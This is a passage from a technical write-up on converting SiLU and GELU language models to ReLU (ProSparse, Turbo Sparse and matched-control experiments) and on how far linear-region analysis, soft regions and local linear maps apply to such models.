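The second step produces most of the further increase in sparsity after the swap. With the swap alone, sparsity in Llama 2 7B was 66% after 35 billion tokens and 65% after 89 billion, so more training didn't increase it. Raising λ slowly also preserves performance better than a fixed penalty, which gave about the same final sparsity but an average score two points lower.

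The whole procedure took 34.6 billion tokens for Llama 2 7B, including 10.5 billion before the penalty began, and 134 billion for the 13B model. The table also includes ReluLLaMA, an earlier public conversion of the same models. The average covers seven groups of tests, including code, reading comprehension and school mathematics.

| Original model | Version | Exact zeros | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
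| Llama 2 7B | Original | – | 38.0 |
| | ReluLLaMA | 67% | 37.6 |
| | ProSparse | 89% | 38.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | Original | – | 44.1 |
| | ReluLLaMA | 72% | 42.7 |
| | ProSparse | 89% | 44.9 |
| MiniCPM 1B | Original | – | 44.4 |
| | ProSparse | 88% | 44.7 |

All three ProSparse models score slightly higher than the originals, but the training data probably explains this. It included ordinary text and also instruction data, such as questions with sample answers, which prepares a model for benchmarks. When Song, Han and colleagues used the same data for a plain ReLU conversion of the 7B model, it averaged 41.4, which is 3.4 points above the original. Replacing SiLU with ReLU is very unlikely to improve a model that much.

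The plain conversion is therefore a fairer baseline, and the 7B ProSparse model scored 2.9 points below it after the same number of tokens. With 89 billion tokens and a slower rise in λ, the gap narrowed to 0.9 points. This comparison measures how much the extra sparsity lowers the score. Measuring the effect of ReLU itself would require a SiLU model trained further on the same data, which the paper doesn't include.

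The averages also hide large gains and losses on individual benchmarks. ReluLLaMA 7B fell from 13.0% to 5.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 44.5% to 38.6% on MMLU. Its rise from 36.8% to 63.2% on TyDi QA, a reading test, largely offset these losses in the average. The 7B ProSparse model improved on TyDi QA and on writing code but dropped from 76.0% to 62.5% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

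The penalty also changes when neurons are active. ReluLLaMA 7B has 66% to 68% zeros on every type of text that Song, Han and colleagues tried, whereas ProSparse 7B has 84% on Wikipedia and 98% on multiple-choice questions. A sparsity of 89% is therefore a result of the penalty and can't be used to estimate how many of the original model's neurons were close to off.

Song, Han and colleagues could not reproduce the high sparsity of the shifted ReLU. Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported that sparsity stayed flat during training, but in these runs it did not. The best-scoring shift reached only 70% sparsity, compared with 66% for plain ReLU. The pre-activation distribution may be less stable than it first appeared, at least when the swap is more drastic.

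### Turbo Sparse and the linear branch

In a gated MLP, a neuron's contribution is also zero if its linear branch is zero. Song, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Turbo Sparse*, used this to increase sparsity. They noticed that relufication leaves the distribution of the linear branch unchanged, with many negative values, and applied ReLU there as well. With their function, dReLU, a neuron contributes

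ReLU(w_gate · x) · ReLU(w_in · x) · w_out

and is active only when both factors are positive.

Turbo Sparse converted Mistral 7B and the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 47B by applying ReLU to both the gate and the linear branch, so a neuron is active only when both are positive. The models were then trained on about 150 billion tokens of web pages, books, code and mathematics, followed by instruction data. About 90% of neurons in the converted Mistral are inactive on a given token. Most of this sparsity probably comes from the signs that the gate and linear branch already had before conversion. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that 78% of gates in Mistral's middle layers were closed. If the linear branch is positive for half of the remaining 22%, both are positive in 11% of neurons, close to the 10% that are active after conversion.

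| Test | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, dReLU | Mixtral 47B | Mixtral 47B, dReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 61.4 | 62.2 | 68.1 | 67.5 |
| HellaSwag | 83.3 | 82.2 | 86.6 | 85.2 |
| MMLU | 62.7 | 63.9 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 46.6 | 48.6 | 56.6 |
| WinoGrande | 79.2 | 76.2 | 83.4 | 82.2 |
| GSM8K | 40.2 | 50.8 | 58.9 | 68.5 |

Both converted models average about two points higher than the originals. The gains come mainly from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and on the other four tests combined they do slightly worse than the originals. The instruction data included a large set of mathematical word problems, so the GSM8K scores again seem to reflect the data more than the activation function.

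Turbo Sparse is informative about relufication in general because dReLU removes so much of what the original neurons do. When its gate is open, an ordinary gated neuron can add or subtract its output weights, but a dReLU neuron can only add them. In Gemma 3 4B, the largest activations have a negative linear branch about as often as a positive one. If Mistral is similar, dReLU deletes around half of the strongest contributions from Mistral's neurons. The scores recovered even though those contributions are much too large to ignore.

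### Changing only the negative side

A full swap to ReLU changes both halves of the curve at once, so it can't show which half caused the damage. Lomeli and colleagues (2025), whose random switching between SiLU and ReLU was introduced in the previous section, also trained models from scratch with one half changed at a time. The table gives these models' losses on held-out text and code.

| Below zero | Above zero | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
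|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | SiLU | 2.122 | 1.974 |
| SiLU | ReLU | 2.124 | 1.980 |
| Zero | SiLU | 2.151 | 2.033 |
| Zero | ReLU | 2.161 | 2.043 |

Using ReLU only for positive pre-activations raises the loss by at most 0.006 nats. Setting the negative side to zero raises it by 0.029 nats in the smaller model and 0.059 in the larger one, which is most of the gap between SiLU and ReLU. These gaps are several times larger than the differences of about 0.01 nats in other from-scratch comparisons. Dam and Gopalakrishnan's much smaller models, by contrast, did equally well without negative outputs. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern is the same at both sizes. The negative side may matter more in larger models, either for its outputs or for the gradient that passes through it.

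Most of this increase in loss disappears if the model trains with some negative outputs first and then briefly with ReLU. Lomeli and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that always used SiLU for positive inputs. For negative inputs, it randomly used SiLU 30% of the time and output zero otherwise. Its loss was 2.143 with the random switching still on and 2.305 when they tested it with plain ReLU. When they used ReLU for the last 5% of training, the loss was 2.138, 0.016 above the SiLU model's.

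In *Model casting & Low-parameter gating*, Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026) convert SiLU models by switching them partway through training to the function that is zero for negative inputs and SiLU for positive ones. They add a penalty, adjusted automatically to reach a chosen sparsity, and compare the result with a SiLU model that has had the same amount of training. One version reached about 90% sparsity with a loss about 0.02 nats (0.93%) above the SiLU model's 2.145. This version used a redesigned gate with fewer parameters from the start of training, so the difference in loss doesn't isolate the effect of removing negative outputs. The model also has a long time to adapt, since more than half of training comes after the switch in the standard schedule.

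### A conversion with a matched control

Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested the effect of removing a trained model's negative gate outputs. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 249 million more tokens of educational web text, scaling the gates' negative outputs by λ as in their from-scratch models. They held λ at 1 for the first 13 million tokens, lowered it steadily to 0 by 131 million tokens, and kept it at 0 for the remaining 118 million. A control run kept SiLU unchanged, starting from the same weights and using the same batches in the same order. They repeated this pair of runs with three different data orders, and ran one pair with Llama-3.2-1B.

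The table gives the loss on 16 short documents. The Qwen figures are averages over the three pairs.

| Tokens (millions) | λ | Qwen, negative outputs removed | Qwen, control | Llama, negative outputs removed | Llama, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.685 | 2.685 | 2.531 | 2.531 |
| 52 | 0.67 | 2.784 | 2.773 | 2.687 | 2.675 |
| 105 | 0.22 | 2.868 | 2.763 | 3.005 | 2.765 |
| 157 | 0 | 2.964 | 2.747 | 3.107 | 2.805 |
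| 210 | 0 | 2.901 | 2.728 | 3.101 | 2.782 |
| 249 | 0 | 2.888 | 2.723 | 3.108 | 2.767 |

By the end, removing the negative outputs had raised Qwen's loss by 0.165 nats and Llama's by 0.341 relative to the control, which multiplies their perplexities by about 1.18 and 1.41. Comparing scores before and after relufication can overstate or understate this effect. Llama's loss rose by 0.236 nats even with SiLU unchanged, so a comparison with the original model would have attributed a rise of 0.577 nats to the removal. In ProSparse, the new data made the converted model look better than the original.

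Performance worsened slowly at first. With a third of the negative outputs gone, the models did about 0.01 nats worse than their controls. With 78% gone, Qwen did 0.105 nats worse and Llama 0.240. These figures suggest that moderately shrinking the dip does much less harm than removing it entirely, though the models were adapting throughout, so the figures don't describe a fixed network.

Removing the negative outputs from all ten of Dam and Gopalakrishnan's gated models without retraining gave losses of at least 3.9. For Qwen, that is an increase of at least 1.2 nats, so training removed at least six sevenths of the increase. The remaining gap may not be permanent, because the models had only 118 million tokens to adapt after λ reached zero, compared with 30 billion in Mirzadeh and colleagues' conversions. Qwen's gap was still narrowing, although more slowly as the learning rate fell. Llama's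 gap kept growing on these documents but shrank from 0.459 to 0.273 nats on held-out text from the training source, so its final size is harder to judge.

The repaired models work differently than before. One sign is damping, the tendency of an MLP to write against what it reads. At the end of training, Qwen's average damping was 0.020 without negative outputs and 0.291 in the control. The writes of adjacent layers in Qwen had partly cancelled before, but now slightly reinforced each other. Their average cosine rose from −0.184 to +0.021, while in the control it was still −0.170. In Llama, it rose from −0.222 to +0.148.

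In Qwen, training restored little of the damping through open weakening neurons, which provide it in GPT-2 and Pythia. Their contribution rose only to 0.043, compared with 0.030 in the control. Instead, the MLPs wrote less along the previous layer's output. Without that output in its input, an MLP wrote along the output's direction by 0.082 of the output's length, compared with 0.202 in the control. The damping had opposed this tendency, so the change looks like a partial adjustment to its absence, although the experiment doesn't show whether this is what lowered the loss.

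### Old weights with a new activation function

Dam and Gopalakrishnan found the same loss of damping in ReluLLaMA and ProSparse, both of which had far more training after the swap.

| Model | Loss | Closed gates | Average damping | Median cosine of input and output weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.02 | 73% | 0.146 | 0.321 |
| ReluLLaMA-7B | 2.10 | 68% | 0.017 | 0.299 |
| ProSparse-7B | 2.15 | 80% | 0.016 | 0.269 |

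Here the input weights are those of the linear branch. Both conversions keep about 11% of the original damping. Their losses are 0.08 and 0.13 nats higher (perplexities about 8% and 14% higher), although Song, Han and colleagues found average benchmark scores within half a point of the original's. Benchmark averages evidently don't always show a difference that is clear in the loss. The new training data complicates this comparison too. ReluLLaMA trained on about 5 billion tokens, partly by imitating another model's predictions, and ProSparse trained with instruction data and a sparsity penalty.

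Conversion changed the weights much less than the behaviour. In all three models, most neurons still write roughly along the direction that their linear branch reads, but with ReLU gates this alignment no longer makes closed neurons damp their input. In Dam and Gopalakrishnan's small models, which were trained without negative outputs from the start, the median cosine between the two directions was about −0.02. ReluLLaMA and ProSparse therefore combine ReLU gates with weights like those of a SwiGLU model, which distinguishes them from both their parent and a model trained with ReLU from the start.

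A conversion can leave the pre-activations and weights largely intact and still remove most of an effect that closed gates had on the whole layer. This is a more serious problem for the argument from stable pre-activations than the fact that the distributions pool many neurons.

### Recovery measures how replaceable the outputs are

Mirzadeh and colleagues provide perhaps the clearest evidence that models can recover from losing something important. In a second stage of conversion, they inserted a ReLU after each normalisation layer, where the original models had no activation function, so that attention layers and MLPs received no negative inputs. About half the entries in the normalised vectors are negative. If the entries are roughly normally distributed, as in Qwen3-8B, the negative ones are about as large in magnitude as the positive ones. ReLU set 51% to 67% of the entries to zero.

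After 50 billion tokens of training, Falcon averaged 64.8% and Llama 66.4%, only 0.4 and 0.7 points below their scores after the first stage. These small drops don't show that the normalised residual stream was already one-sided. Similarly, good scores after replacing the activation function with ReLU don't show that the original neurons behaved like ReLU neurons, though that conclusion is easier to accept because GELU and SiLU resemble ReLU.

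A model's performance just after a swap is better evidence about its original neurons than its performance after retraining, which shows how well other weights can do the same job without the outputs that changed. In these experiments, removing negative outputs raises the loss by at most a few tenths of a nat after retraining, far less than it does without retraining.

Relufication adds to the evidence from training with ReLU from scratch. Because the conversion needs only a few percent of the original training, it shows that a good ReLU solution exists fairly close to the original weights. The converted neurons probably still compute much of what the original neurons did, especially where a neuron is strongly active. Benchmark scores and pooled distributions can't identify which neurons still do the same job, so researchers would have to compare the original and converted models neuron by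 neuron on the same text.

Until someone makes that comparison, findings about a converted model need a separate check before anyone applies them to the original. For example, *SVDP* (2026) describes a method for predicting which neurons will be inactive and tests it on ProSparse, Turbo Sparse and a similar conversion of Qwen2 7B. The method can also be applied directly to SiLU models, but according to the paper, this can substantially reduce accuracy when the model generates long texts.

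## Applying linear-region analysis to models with GELU or SiLU

Linear-region analysis describes a layer by its on/off codes instead of its continuous activations. Researchers can use the codes to cluster inputs, find the boundaries between regions, identify the linear map that applies to an input, or predict what the layer would do if its input changed. Each of these uses needs its own evidence in GELU and SiLU models, because the code doesn't determine the linear map exactly as it does in a plain ReLU layer.

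### Clustering inputs by their codes

Exact codes are often too specific to group inputs. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) counts the codes in a two-layer ReLU transformer with 256 active neurons in each MLP. Among 220,738 samples, the first layer had 67,313 different codes and the second had 145,834, or about 1.5 samples per code. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP, so nearly every token probably has its own code.

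Black and colleagues therefore grouped codes that were similar rather than identical, using Hamming distance, the number of neurons on which two codes differ. In a ReLU layer, each difference changes the linear map by one term, so codes that differ in few neurons usually have similar maps. This can fail if a neuron has unusually large weights, because Hamming distance counts every neuron equally.

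They tested the method on GPT-2 small with a random sample from the Pile, a large collection of text. For each token, they replaced the neurons' pre-activations with ones and zeros, forming a binary code. They then clustered the tokens by these codes with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points. Some codes covered a single MLP, and others combined several layers.

The clusters Black and colleagues present have recognisable themes. One early-layer cluster groups "http" with "https", and a later cluster contains different words for groups of patients in medical trials. Codes that joined the last three to five layers gave clusters for references to figures and tables, decimal points in numbers, words followed by commas, and spans of time. Clustering the continuous activations also gave mostly coherent groups. But they show examples rather than a score, so we can't tell how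 often the code clusters are coherent or how they compare with the continuous-activation clusters.

Converting pre-activations to ones and zeros discards their distance from zero, including differences between negative values like those in Kong and colleagues' example from Pythia. Black and colleagues point out that the full code of ones and zeros still confines the input to a small region, so the other neurons can be used to recover much of the lost information.

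A calculation with random weights shows how much the code retains. If a neuron's boundary is a random plane through the origin, two inputs separated by an angle θ fall on opposite sides of it with probability θ/180°. With 3,072 such neurons, inputs 30° apart would differ on about 512 entries, give or take 21, so the Hamming distance would give the angle to within about one degree. Normalisation gives the inputs to an MLP nearly the same length, so their similarity depends mostly on the angle between them.

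Meaningful clusters are weak evidence that GPT-2 uses linear regions, because codes from an MLP with random weights might produce similar clusters. The trained residual stream already places similar tokens close together. Researchers could test this by replacing the MLP's input weights with random ones and repeating the clustering. If the clusters still had common themes, those themes would come from the input rather than from the boundaries the MLP learned.

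Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, compares on/off and continuous activations more directly in GPT-2 small. Balogh fitted one linear map from each MLP's inputs to its outputs, and used the size of the remaining error to decide which tokens needed nonlinear processing. On/off features predicted this decision with 79.2% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for continuous activations. But continuous activations explained 36% of the variance in the size of the nonlinear correction, compared with 22% for on/off features.

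Balogh counted a neuron as on if its GELU output exceeded 0.1, which requires a pre-activation of about 0.18, so these on/off states differ slightly from the usual codes. The main pattern involved eight neurons in the last layer. Seven were usually on, and the eighth was active for 94.7% of tokens when all seven were off but for only 0.5% when all seven were on. The pattern remained at thresholds from 0.01 to 1, although it became weaker, and it was absent in an untrained model.

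Removing the last MLP raised perplexity by 43.3% on tokens where the seven neurons were off and by 10.1% where they were all on. The neurons' on/off states therefore help identify when the MLP matters. This experiment doesn't test whether a ReLU map reproduces what the MLP computes.

Evidence about the boundaries themselves comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier with ReLU. Black and colleagues measured the density of boundaries between two activations by dividing the Hamming distance between their codes by the ordinary distance between the activations. The density was slightly higher between images of different classes than between images of the same class, and the difference grew in later layers. An untrained network did not show this pattern. Black and colleagues did not repeat the test in GPT-2, where boundaries are gradual.

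### A layer with two neurons

A small example shows what goes wrong when a ReLU map stands in for a GELU layer. Take a plain MLP with two inputs, two neurons and one output:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂

z₂ = x₁ − x₂

y = f(z₁) + 2f(z₂)

where f is the activation function. Consider the region where the first neuron is on and the second is off. With ReLU, the second neuron contributes nothing, so the layer's affine map is

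y = x₁ + x₂

and its slope is 1 in both inputs. The table compares this map with the true outputs for GELU and SiLU at five points in the region.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Pre-activations (z₁, z₂) | ReLU | GELU | SiLU | GELU's slopes in x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) | (5, −5) | 5 | 5.000 | 4.900 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| (0, 3) | (3, −3) | 3 | 2.988 | 2.573 | 0.99, 1.04 |
| (1.125, 1.875) | (3, −0.75) | 3 | 2.656 | 2.376 | 1.01, 1.01 |
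| (1.45, 1.55) | (3, −0.1) | 3 | 2.904 | 2.763 | 1.85, 0.17 |
| (0, 0.75) | (0.75, −0.75) | 0.75 | 0.240 | 0.028 | 1.00, 1.00 |

Far from both boundaries, the ReLU map is almost exact for GELU. For SiLU, the map's output is still 0.43 too high when both pre-activations are 3 away from zero. At (0, 0.75), which is fairly close to both boundaries, the map's output is more than three times the GELU output.

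The output and slope errors peak at different values of z₂. When z₂ = −0.75, the GELU output is 0.34 below the ReLU map, but the slopes are nearly right. When z₂ = −0.1, the output error is only 0.10, but the slopes are 1.85 and 0.17 instead of 1 and 1. A researcher who checks only the output could therefore accept a map that badly mispredicts how the output changes with the input.

The three middle rows also have the same value of z₁, so ReLU gives them the same output. The GELU outputs differ because the second neuron still responds to its input while it is nominally off.

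### Soft regions

Soft regions replace the ones and zeros with fractions. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, treat a ReLU neuron as a choice between two affine functions, 0 and z. A hard code chooses the larger one. A soft code gives the function z a weight p between 0 and 1, chosen to maximise

c p z + (1 − c) H(p)

where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy, which is largest at p = ½. The parameter c, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the choice favours the larger function over an even mixture. Setting the derivative to zero gives

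p = σ(cz / (1 − c))

and the neuron's output is pz. This is the Swish function with β = c / (1 − c), so c = ½ gives SiLU. GELU fits the same description if p is Φ(z), the probability that z stays positive after the addition of standard normal noise.

For a plain layer, let P be the diagonal matrix of these weights. Then

MLP(x) = W_out P (W_in x + b_in) + b_out

This equals the average output over every possible on/off code if each neuron is on independently with probability p. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and therefore 2^3,072 such codes, but the formula computes the average output with a single matrix and a constant vector.

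The probabilities come from an assumed noise model and shouldn't be taken literally, because a given input lies on a definite side of every boundary. Most of the 2^3,072 codes in the average don't correspond to any real region, because 3,072 planes can divide a 768-dimensional space into at most about 2^2,492 regions. Balestriero and Baraniuk treat each neuron separately and show that combining neurons in one probabilistic model is simple if their input weights are orthogonal, but 3,072 weight vectors can't all be orthogonal in 768 dimensions.

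The soft map is exact at the input where it is computed, but not elsewhere. In the two-neuron example, the GELU layer's soft map at (1.45, 1.55) is

y = 1.92x₁ + 0.08x₂

which gives the correct output of 2.904. At the nearby point (1.125, 1.875), the same map gives 2.306, while the true output is 2.656. The error of 0.35 is about as large as that of the ReLU map.

A nonlinear GELU or SiLU layer has no exactly linear regions, however the input space is divided. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that SwiGLU and GEGLU layers are real-analytic, meaning that around every point they equal a convergent power series. If a real-analytic function is affine throughout any small region, it is affine everywhere.

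A piecewise linear network can always approximate a model with GELU or SiLU. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) argues that small ReLU networks can replace the smooth activation functions so that the output changes by less than a chosen error on a given dataset. The argument is only that such a network exists, and it doesn't limit how many regions the network needs or guarantee that its slopes are accurate.

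The replacement would also need more than one on/off state per neuron. A standard estimate from GELU's curvature suggests that it takes about seven or eight straight pieces to keep the error below 0.01, and more than 20 to keep it below 0.001. In practice, Ma and Wolfinger interpret a hidden vector by running the later layers with each token attending only to itself. This requires no training or replacement network, so their results don't test the approximation.

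Another option is a code with three states. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) studies functions that are exactly zero below −a, exactly linear above a, and quadratic in between. Three small GPT-style models that learned a during training ended with values between 0.70 and 1.02. These functions performed competitively with standard ones, so they may suit new models. An existing GELU model is not piecewise quadratic, but replacing its GELU with one of these functions would approximate it more closely than replacing it with ReLU.

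### How far a local linear map reaches

A linear map can match a model's output at one input without describing how the model behaves in a region around that input. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, computes such maps for entire models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The method runs the model on one text and then treats the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of each activation as constants. The resulting map is linear in the input embeddings and reproduces the final output vector for that text with a relative error of about one in a million.

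This accuracy follows from how the method builds the map, so it isn't evidence that the model is nearly linear. Golden notes that the map may be extremely different a short distance away and that the model is not piecewise linear.

The linear map is also not unique. A SwiGLU neuron's output, SiLU(g) · u, is linear in u if we hold SiLU(g) constant, as Golden's method does. The output also equals σ(g) u · g, which is linear in g if we hold σ(g) u constant. With g = −1 and u = 2, both versions give −0.54, but the first attributes the output to the direction that the linear branch reads, and the second to the direction that the gate reads. Since both match the model's output exactly, we can't use that match to tell which attribution is right.

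Comparing the model's true derivatives at different inputs is more informative. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) found in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* that the matrices of derivatives (Jacobians) at different activations in the same layer were strongly correlated. One linear map may therefore be a useful approximation for many inputs. However, the blocks they describe include the residual connection, which adds the same identity matrix to every Jacobian, so the correlation may be weaker evidence about the MLPs than it appears.

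Patrawala and colleagues measured how accurate a layer's Jacobian remains as its input changes. They added or removed a fraction of what the previous layer wrote to the residual stream and compared the layer's actual response with the linear prediction. For fractions below a tenth, the error was consistently around 5%. They tested 46 Jacobians, each for a whole transformer layer, so this error reflects attention and normalisation as well as the MLP.

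Many interpretability questions involve much larger changes. For example, a researcher might remove the previous layer's write entirely to study what the next layer does with it. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that this changed the sign of 9% to 13% of the next MLP's gate pre-activations in ten gated models. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 14,300 gates in each layer, that would mean crossing roughly 1,300 to 1,900 boundaries. Removing the write therefore almost certainly moves the input to a different region.

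The gates that changed sign carried only 3.4% to 6.0% of the activation mass, less than their share of the neurons. This favors approximate analysis, because most of the layer's activity was in gates whose on/off state stayed the same. The old local map can still be inaccurate, because the gates that kept their signs may have changed their values, and small contributions can matter if their output weights align.

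### Gated layers have quadratic regions

Replacing SiLU with ReLU in a gated MLP does not make it piecewise linear. Within a region, each open neuron still contributes

(w_gate · x)(w_in · x) w_out

which multiplies two linear functions of x. The layer is therefore quadratic within each region.

Suppose an open gate has a pre-activation of 2 and its linear branch has a value of 3, so their product is 6. If a change in the input raises the gate to 3 and the linear branch to 4, the product becomes 12. The best local linear map at the starting point predicts 6 + 3 + 2 = 11. In general, if the gate changes by Δg and the linear branch by Δu, the linear prediction is off by exactly Δg × Δu, even though the gate stays open throughout.

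An exact description of a region is still possible, but it is more complicated. The layer's output along a direction r is xᵀQx, where

Q = Σ (w_out · r) w_gate w_inᵀ

with the sum over open neurons only. Each output direction has its own matrix Q. In a model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, such as Mistral 7B, a region therefore needs 4,096 matrices where a plain ReLU layer needs one matrix and a constant vector.

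Methods for quadratic layers could help with this analysis. Dam and Gopalakrishnan mention work by Pearce and colleagues (2025) that analyses gated MLPs with no activation function directly from their weights. Within one region, a ReGLU layer is such an MLP with its closed neurons removed. The Turbo Sparse conversion, which applies ReLU to both branches, also makes the layer quadratic within each region, but each code must then record the signs of both branches.

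Normalisation adds another nonlinearity in both plain and gated models. RMSNorm, which most recent gated models use, divides the residual stream by its root mean square. This doesn't move the boundaries of gates without a bias, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign of a gate's pre-activation. It does change the map within each region. Doubling the residual stream doesn't change the normalised input or the MLP's output, whereas a linear map would double the output.

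GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, and its neurons have biases. Their boundaries are flat in the space of normalised inputs but generally curved in the residual stream. Ma and Wolfinger's theorem about linear regions in transformers leaves out normalisation, so it doesn't cover these models as they are normally run.

When ReLU replaces the original activation function, the MLPs in GPT-2 and Falcon 7B become piecewise linear in their normalised inputs, while those in Llama and Mistral become piecewise quadratic.

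### Three ways to apply the analysis

Researchers can treat the original model as if it used ReLU, analyse a relufied version, or use soft regions. The table shows the uses that the evidence supports.

| Use | Original treated as a ReLU model | Relufied model | Soft regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering inputs | Some support in GPT-2 | Possible, but the clusters describe the converted model | Plausible but untested in language models |
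| Locating boundaries | Approximate, because the change is gradual | Exact for the converted model | Same boundaries, with distance retained |
| Local maps | Approximate, with an error that needs measuring | Exact for a plain MLP and quadratic for a gated one | Exact only at the chosen input |
| Causal claims | Need a test in the original | Apply to the converted model | Need a test at the size of the intervention |

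Treating the original GELU or SiLU model as a ReLU model is the simplest option and leaves its weights unchanged. Clustering has the most support, since Black and colleagues found coherent groups and Balogh found that on/off states predict when GPT-2's MLPs act nonlinearly. To validate clusters, researchers should score them on held-out text and compare them with clusters from continuous activations and from random weights.

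Region boundaries are harder to interpret with GELU or SiLU because the slope changes gradually. GELU's slope rises from 0 to 1 as the pre-activation goes from about −0.75 to 0.75, and SiLU's does so from about −1.28 to 1.28. Under the rough normal distribution fitted earlier to Llama 7B's gate pre-activations, about 90% fall within the SiLU interval, so most gates would not be clearly on one side of the boundary. A useful check is to move the boundary from zero to other values, such as −0.5 or 0.5, and see whether the conclusions change.

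Researchers can validate a local map in a plain MLP by replacing the activation function with ReLU in that layer alone and measuring the error in the layer's output on ordinary text, with and without a constant correction. The slopes need a separate test, as the two-neuron example shows. Researchers can check a causal claim by making the proposed change in the original model and comparing the result with the prediction.

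A relufied model has real boundaries between linear regions, so its codes need no approximation. This makes it the best of the three options for studying exact regions, particularly when the original model has plain MLPs, as Falcon 7B does. However, the findings may not apply to the original. Relufied versions of Llama 2 7B kept only about 11% of the original's damping, so a relufied model can process the outputs of earlier layers differently from the original even when their benchmark scores are similar.

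To test whether a finding transfers, researchers could compare the original and relufied models neuron by neuron, then make the same intervention in both and compare the effects. Giving a copy of the original model the same further training, but keeping its activation function, would help separate the effect of ReLU from that of the training.

Soft codes keep information that hard (on/off) codes lose. With GELU, pre-activations of −0.7 and −3 have soft codes of 0.24 and 0.001, but both have a hard code of 0. Soft codes might therefore give better clusters, although very negative pre-activations still become almost indistinguishable. To check this, researchers could test whether soft codes predict the next layer's response, or a known property of the text, better than hard codes.

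Soft maps reproduce the output at the chosen input by construction, so testing whether they are useful requires other inputs. To test a causal claim about an earlier layer's write, for example, researchers could remove 5%, 10%, 50% and then all of it, and compare the predicted and actual responses each time. For small changes, an ordinary Jacobian is a better starting point than a soft map because it uses the correct slopes. For complete removal, running the model on the changed input gives the answer directly, without assuming that its neurons behave like ReLU neurons.
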